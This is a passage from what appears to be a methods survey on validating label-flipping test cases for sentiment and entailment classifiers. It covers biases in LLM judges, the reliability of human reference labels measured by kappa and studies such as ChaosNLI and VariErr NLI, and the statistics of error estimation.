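A tester can ask a judge "What is the sentiment of this review?" or "Is 'negative' the right label for this review?" The second question is convenient because the tester doesn't have to compare the answer with the intended label, but it suggests a label that the judge may simply agree with. The judges in *Truth or Twist?* were asked the first kind of question, so their excess flips on film reviews can't come from seeing the intended label.

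Evidence from other tasks indicates that a displayed label can change a judge model's verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) had judge models compare two summaries written by the same language model. One was labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of a more traditional program. Compared with judging the summaries without labels, between 29% and 51% of the probability moved towards the verdict that the labels favoured, depending on the judge, and none moved the other way. A different prompting method reduced the shift to 1% or less.

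Showing a validator the intended label could roughly double the share of wrong labels among the cases it accepts. In the earlier example, a batch has 900 valid cases and 100 invalid ones, and the validator accepts 90% of the valid cases and 20% of the invalid ones. If showing the intended label turned 30% of its rejections into acceptances, it would accept 837 valid cases instead of 810, and 44 invalid ones instead of 20. The share of wrong labels among accepted cases would rise from 2.4% to 5.0%. The 30% is an assumption, because the experiment with summaries did not test sentiment or entailment labels.

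The tester should hide the intended label from the judge, since a program can compare it with the judge's answer afterwards. The tester should also hide the name of the generator. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) first had models score selections from stories without knowing who had made them. Most gave their own selections higher scores, but this apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. When the researchers added labels naming the author, the scores changed even if the labels were false. Most often, judges raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered those of work labelled as another model's.

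The blind results from Wang and colleagues show no clear self-preference either. Generators judging their own rewrites found almost as many flips as Phi4-14B did on SST-2, and about three points fewer on SNLI. A generator with no self-preference can still misread a sentence the same way when writing it and when judging it, so an independent judge is a sensible precaution.

Worked examples in the prompt can also influence a judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that an unbalanced mix of accepted and rejected examples could make a judge accept more answers, but not fewer. Balancing the examples removed this inflation, but individual verdicts were still unreliable. The paper recommends testing a judge with at least four different sets of examples and with no examples. It studied only one generator and one judge. Wang and colleagues used no examples, so this bias doesn't explain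 their results.

### Newer judge models

Judge models from 2026 do better on tasks close to entailment, but the available studies don't repeat the flip-rate comparison. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast decided whether a source supported a claim. They agreed with one human annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of 102 claims, and more often with a second annotator on a separate sample. The two annotators agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both read. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims the first annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

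The difference between two flip rates can't exceed the share of cases on which the judge and the person disagree. Agreement of 80% to 90% would therefore limit the gap to at most 10 to 20 points, below the 22.78-point gap for the older judges. That suggests progress, but the claims were not rewrites designed to reverse a label, and the researchers balanced their samples using Gemini's own verdicts. GPT-6 Astra's low error count in *JEV-as-a-Judge* also suggests progress, but it too comes from a related task with ordinary texts.

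Even a newer judge can agree poorly with people on texts not used to adjust its prompt. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) compared judges with human labels for whether a text was faithful to its source data. The researchers adjusted the prompt using DeepSeek and 540 labelled texts, then tested it on 108 others. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses; a value of 1 means perfect agreement. DeepSeek's kappa fell from 0.555 on the first set to 0.350 on the second, while Kimi's stayed at 0.71. Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with people on both sets but cost too much to use on all the data.

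The gap has therefore probably narrowed for label-flipping rewrites, but nobody has measured by how much. To test this directly, researchers could give a current judge model and several careful readers the same rewrites, including failed edits, and compare their labels text by text.

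## How far the human reference can be trusted

Researchers measure a validator's errors by comparing its decisions with people's, so any mistakes the people make count against the validator. The results also depend on the question people are asked, because someone who has to choose a label and someone who only has to approve one can reach different verdicts on the same text.

### What kappa measures

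The usual check on human labels is how often readers agree, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. In an invented example, two readers decide whether each of 100 edited texts has kept its label.

| | Second reader: kept | Second reader: changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: kept | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| First reader: changed | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 90% of the texts. But both answer "kept" 85% of the time, and two people who gave answers in those proportions without reading anything would still agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of them. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

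κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both readers had answered "kept" for half of the texts, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Kappa therefore tends to be lower when most texts belong to one category, even if the readers are equally careful. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two readers.

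Three studies of generated test cases report a kappa:

| Source | What readers decided | What they saw | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Which label fits the new text | The new text, and the original for a separate question about meaning | 0.76 |
| Wang and colleagues | Which label fits the new text | The new text | 0.55 |
| *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* | Whether the original label still holds, and whether the text is fluent | Both texts and the original label | 0.50 |

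These kappa values don't rank the studies by quality, because readers can agree more often and still have a lower kappa. In the explanation-guided study, readers thought that about 82% of the texts had kept their label. If the kappa of 0.50 described that question alone, two readers would have agreed on about 86% of the texts. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.55 means that they agreed on only about 78%.

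The 0.76 is probably too high. Huang and colleagues calculated it after two experienced annotators had re-evaluated doubtful cases. The researchers chose 21 cases because the workers had found them difficult or had given three different labels, and another 66 because the workers' label differed from the intended one although the workers considered the meaning similar. Huang and colleagues describe no matching check of cases where the workers had agreed with the intended label despite a large change in meaning, so the re-evaluation was more likely to remove false alarms than to add them. The 66 cases are 13% of the sample, so they could have changed the 44% false alarm rate by at most 13 points.

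Huang and colleagues found these 66 cases odd, reasoning that a label can't change unless the meaning does. But the source input may have been mislabeled, in which case even a perfect paraphrase would be given the same wrong label. Having people label the source inputs as well would distinguish mistakes in the dataset from mistakes in the edit.

When a text's readers reached no majority, Wang and colleagues chose the label themselves. For a text with two readers, this means they settled every disagreement. If most texts had two readers and the labels were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 implies that they chose between a fifth and a third of the labels.

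### When 100 people label the same pair

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 crowd workers rate each of nearly 500 entailment pairs on a graded scale instead of choosing one of three labels. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) write in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* that this work showed the workers' disagreements were reproducible and not just the result of carelessness.

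Nie and colleagues kept the three labels and built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new annotations for each of 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MultiNLI. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. New workers had to pass a test of five easy pairs, which 40% failed, and hidden checks later removed another 14%.

The majority label among the 100 new annotators differed from the original majority label for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. The researchers selected pairs with low agreement, so these rates don't apply to the full datasets. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MultiNLI development set. In one of the changed pairs, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the original five annotators chose entailment,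 but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral.

Nie and colleagues then had a separate panel of 100 people label 200 pairs from each dataset. The second panel's majority matched the first panel's for 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MultiNLI pairs, but matched the original labels for only 77.5% and 66%. A panel of 100 is much more reliable than five people, but it still can't reliably label a pair that divides readers almost evenly. For one SNLI pair, about whether a person gliding with a parachute is "falling to safety", 50 people chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

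Most audits of test cases use two or three readers. If 60% of competent readers would choose one label and 40% another, a majority of three readers picks the less common label 35% of the time, and a majority of five does so 32% of the time. Some labels counted as wrong in a small audit would therefore be counted as right with different readers.

### Mistakes and different readings

A count of votes doesn't show whether the minority misread the text or understood it in another reasonable way. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues tried to separate the two in *VariErr NLI* (2024). Four annotators, all with training in computational linguistics, labelled 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. They could give more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons without names and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

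The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it later rejected their own reason. By this rule, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, or 14.7%, counting each label once per pair. The other 749 still average 1.5 labels per pair, so by this standard much of the disagreement was not error. Agreement, measured on a scale similar to kappa that allows several labels, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the annotators withdrew their own mistakes. It reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only labels that had a reason at least two of the other three annotators accepted.

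The paper also reports errors in 188 of the 500 pairs. The same rule can't produce that figure, because 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 pairs. The 188 may be all the pairs in which someone withdrew a reason, even if another reason still supported the label.

The error rate depends on who judges the labels. The other annotators' votes would reject 236 of the 878 labels, or 27%, nearly twice as many as the people who gave them withdrew. In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. The one person who had answered "contradiction" later withdrew that label, so it counts as an error, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. Counting withdrawn labels as errors also misses any mistake that a person repeats when rechecking their own label.

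Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these labels. When they assumed that each pair has one true label, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for other pairs. This result is partly circular, because they had identified ambiguity from the annotations. When they counted as errors only the labels that annotators later rejected themselves, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous pairs, since annotators mostly stood by their own readings of those pairs.

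Chew and colleagues also found that some judges were consistently stricter than others. An average judge accepted a typical label about 90% of the time. Their estimates imply that a judge one standard deviation stricter would accept it about 76% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient about 97%. These figures are rough because there were only four judges, but the differences are large enough to distort an audit. If a strict person reads the cases the validator accepted and a lenient person reads the ones it rejected, the validator will look worse than it is. Each reader should therefore get a random mixture of both.

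### Language models as detectors of label errors

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether models could find the 129 errors. GPT-4 scored the annotators' reasons, and the researchers used the scores to rank all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. A random order would put about 15 errors in the first 100 places. GPT-4's ranking put 46 there, and a ranking based on the other annotators' votes put 47. GPT-4 did worse further down the list, so its average precision, which summarises the whole ranking, was only 31.3, compared with 46.5 for the annotators and 14.7 for chance.

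A later test, *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025), had four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models write their own reasons for every label and then score those reasons. Llama 3.3 70B did best: 31 of the first 100 labels in its ranking were errors, and its average precision was 26.8. The two smaller models were close to chance. The task was harder than GPT-4's because the models didn't see the human reasons. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

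Even GPT-4's ranking would be a poor basis for deleting labels automatically. Removing its 100 most suspicious labels would discard 54 good ones and leave 83 errors. The ranking would be more useful for choosing which labels people should recheck.

Zuo and colleagues also found a reason to doubt the human corrections. They trained small classifiers to predict how the ChaosNLI workers had divided their votes on other pairs. When they removed the labels that the annotators had withdrawn from the training data, a standard measure of the gap between predicted and actual votes rose by nearly half. The annotators may have withdrawn some labels that many other readers would choose, but the predictions may also have worsened because the training data was less varied.

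### Thinner evidence for sentiment

There is much less evidence of this kind for sentiment. None of the three studies in the kappa table reports a separate kappa for it. Chew and colleagues mention sentiment as a task where the true label may differ from person to person, but they tested only entailment.

The pooled kappa from Wang and colleagues does help with one puzzle. Their readers thought that only 58% of the rewritten film reviews had changed sentiment, while most judge models reported far more. Random mistakes by the readers could lower the rate. If each reader mislabels a share e of texts at random, and the two labels are equally common, then:

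κ = (1 − 2e)²

A kappa of 0.55 corresponds to each reader mislabelling about 13% of texts. If 95% of the reviews had really changed, such readers would still have reported about 83%. To report 58%, they would have had to mislabel about 41% of texts, which would have put kappa close to zero. So random mistakes explain the low rate only if agreement on sentiment was far below the pooled kappa. Otherwise, many of the rewrites failed, or something such as the confusing instructions misled the readers in the same direction.

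### Asking for a label or showing one

In a blind design, readers label the new text without knowing the intended label. This avoids pushing them towards the generator's answer, but nearly all their mistakes on valid cases make those cases look invalid. Suppose 10% of cases are invalid, there are two labels, and readers mislabel 5% of texts at random. Out of 1,000 cases, they will wrongly reject 45 of the 900 valid ones and wrongly accept 5 of the 100 invalid ones, so 14% will appear invalid. When the original label was already doubtful, the resulting disagreement is also counted as a fault in the edit.

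In an informed design, readers see the intended label and decide whether it holds. This is easier and prevents some careless errors, but readers may approve a label they would not have chosen. With the newspaper preprints, two annotators accepted "contradiction" after reading the reason for it, though neither had picked it in the first round. An informed design therefore tests whether readers find a label defensible, and a blind design is needed to learn which label they think is best.

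Models also become more lenient when they see only one side. In the experiments by Zuo and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B gave its reasons an average score of 0.85 when it saw each one alone, but 0.65 when it saw its reasons for all the labels together. This is evidence about models, not people, but it suggests showing readers the case for every plausible label.

In the explanation-guided study, which used an informed design, readers rejected 10 of the 189 cases (5.3%) that the entailment filter had accepted. If seeing the original label led them to approve one invalid case in four, the true figure would be about 7%. The opposite bias is also possible, because a reader who compares two versions notices the edit and may answer "changed" when the meaning is different but the label still fits. None of the three studies gave the same texts to blind and informed readers, so the size of either effect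 is unknown.

A tester can combine the two designs. One group labels the source inputs and follow-up inputs in random order, without seeing any labels. A second group then reads only the cases where the first group's label differs from the intended one, along with a reason for each candidate label. Cases that the second group can't settle are disputed, and the tester has to decide how to count them.

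### What to do with disputed cases

Discarding disputed cases leaves a test with clear labels but also makes it easier. Nie and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and similar models of the time on sentence pairs grouped by how much people agreed on the label. Accuracy was about 90% where people agreed most and about 50% where they agreed least. Some of those failures were real errors, but in others the model had chosen the less popular of two reasonable answers. A tester who discards disputed cases should report how many there were, because the cases kept from two generators can be equally clean even if the tester discarded a much larger share from one than from the other.

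**Keeping a distribution of labels** preserves the disagreement among readers. If 60 of 100 readers choose entailment and 40 choose neutral, the tester compares those shares with the model's probabilities. This suits studying whether a model's confidence matches human opinion, but it gives no simple pass or fail and needs many readers. With 100 readers, the standard error of each share is up to five percentage points. With three, each share can only be zero, one-third, two-thirds or one. Nie and colleagues paid up to about $0.50 for ten labels, so 100 labels for one case would cost up to about $5.

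The distribution also includes mistakes. Even the workers who passed the checks were right only about 92% of the time on pairs with an almost unanimous answer, so a label chosen by 5% of readers may reflect only carelessness.

**Accepting several answers** avoids most false alarms from disputed cases, because a model fails only if it gives an answer that no careful reader defends. For the parachute pair, both "entailment" and "neutral" would pass. But this also weakens the test. With the 1.5 labels per pair that remained in *VariErr NLI*, random guessing would pass half the time instead of a third. In sentiment tests with only two labels, every model passes a case that accepts both, so the tester might as well discard it.

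Chew and colleagues recommend choosing between a single label and the distribution of labels according to why annotators disagree. If everyone finds the same items difficult, a single label is reasonable, and clearer instructions may help. They recommend keeping the distribution if the same people keep reading texts differently. For tests meant to find faults, accepting several answers is often more practical, since a developer needs to know which outputs are definitely wrong.

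### How many accepted cases to read

After filtering, the tester can estimate the share of wrong labels by having people read a random sample of the accepted cases. Suppose they read n = 200 and find 10 wrong labels, so the observed share p̂ is 5%. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval for the true share, with z = 1.96:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The result is about 2.7% to 9%. For a classifier that is 95% accurate, false alarms could therefore make up about a third to two-thirds of the reported failures.

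Nahum and colleagues used a more cautious method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, on samples of 160 items from existing datasets. The lower limit on the error rate for the whole dataset was 3.0% where about 6% of the sampled labels were wrong, and 15.8% where 21% were wrong.

A sample with no errors only limits how high the error rate is likely to be. If 1% of labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample of 300 rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, and a clean sample of n rules out rates above about 3/n. The earlier limit for testing a model that is 99% accurate was one invalid case in 900. Confirming that limit would take about 2,700 readings without finding an error.

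These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Two hundred sentences from ten templates are not independent, because one bad template can make 20 of them wrong at once. The tester should take only one or a few sentences from each of many templates or source inputs.

The intervals also leave out the readers' own mistakes. If readers wrongly reject 3% of valid cases, they will report about six errors in a sample of 200 valid cases. A second reading of the rejected cases removes many of these errors, but the tester should also have some of the approved cases read again. Rereading only the rejected cases can only lower the estimated error rate, as the re-evaluation of the 66 cases from Huang and colleagues probably did.

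### Correcting for an imperfect validator

A tester may also want to know how many cases were invalid before filtering, for example to compare two generators. The share that the validator rejects is not the answer, because it rejects some valid cases and misses some invalid ones. Let q be the share it rejects, t the share of invalid cases it catches, f its false rejection rate and p the unknown share of invalid cases. The rejected cases are the invalid ones it catches plus the valid ones it wrongly rejects:

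q = tp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

If the validator rejects 30% of cases, catches 80% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejects 20% of the valid ones, then the share of invalid cases is p = (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or about 17%. Of every 1,000 cases, about 167 are invalid, and the validator misses about 33 of them. It accepts 700 cases, so about 4.8% of those are invalid.

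The estimate is sensitive to the false rejection rate. If that rate were 15% instead of 20%, the same 30% rejection rate would imply that 23% of cases were invalid, and if it were 25%, only 9%. For example, the entailment filter in the explanation-guided study caught 42 of 52 invalid cases and wrongly rejected 66 of 245 valid ones. If it rejected 30% of a new batch, the formula would give an invalid share of about 6%. But with only 245 valid cases, the false rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 33%. At the lower end, about 14% of the new batch would be invalid, and at the upper end the formula gives a negative number.

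A validator's error rates may also change with the generator, the kind of edit or the length of the texts. Having people read samples of both the accepted and the rejected cases from the new batch is therefore safer than relying on error rates from another study. If the validator accepted 70% of the batch, and 5% of the accepted cases and 44% of the rejected ones are invalid, the invalid share of the whole batch is 0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 44%, or about 17%.
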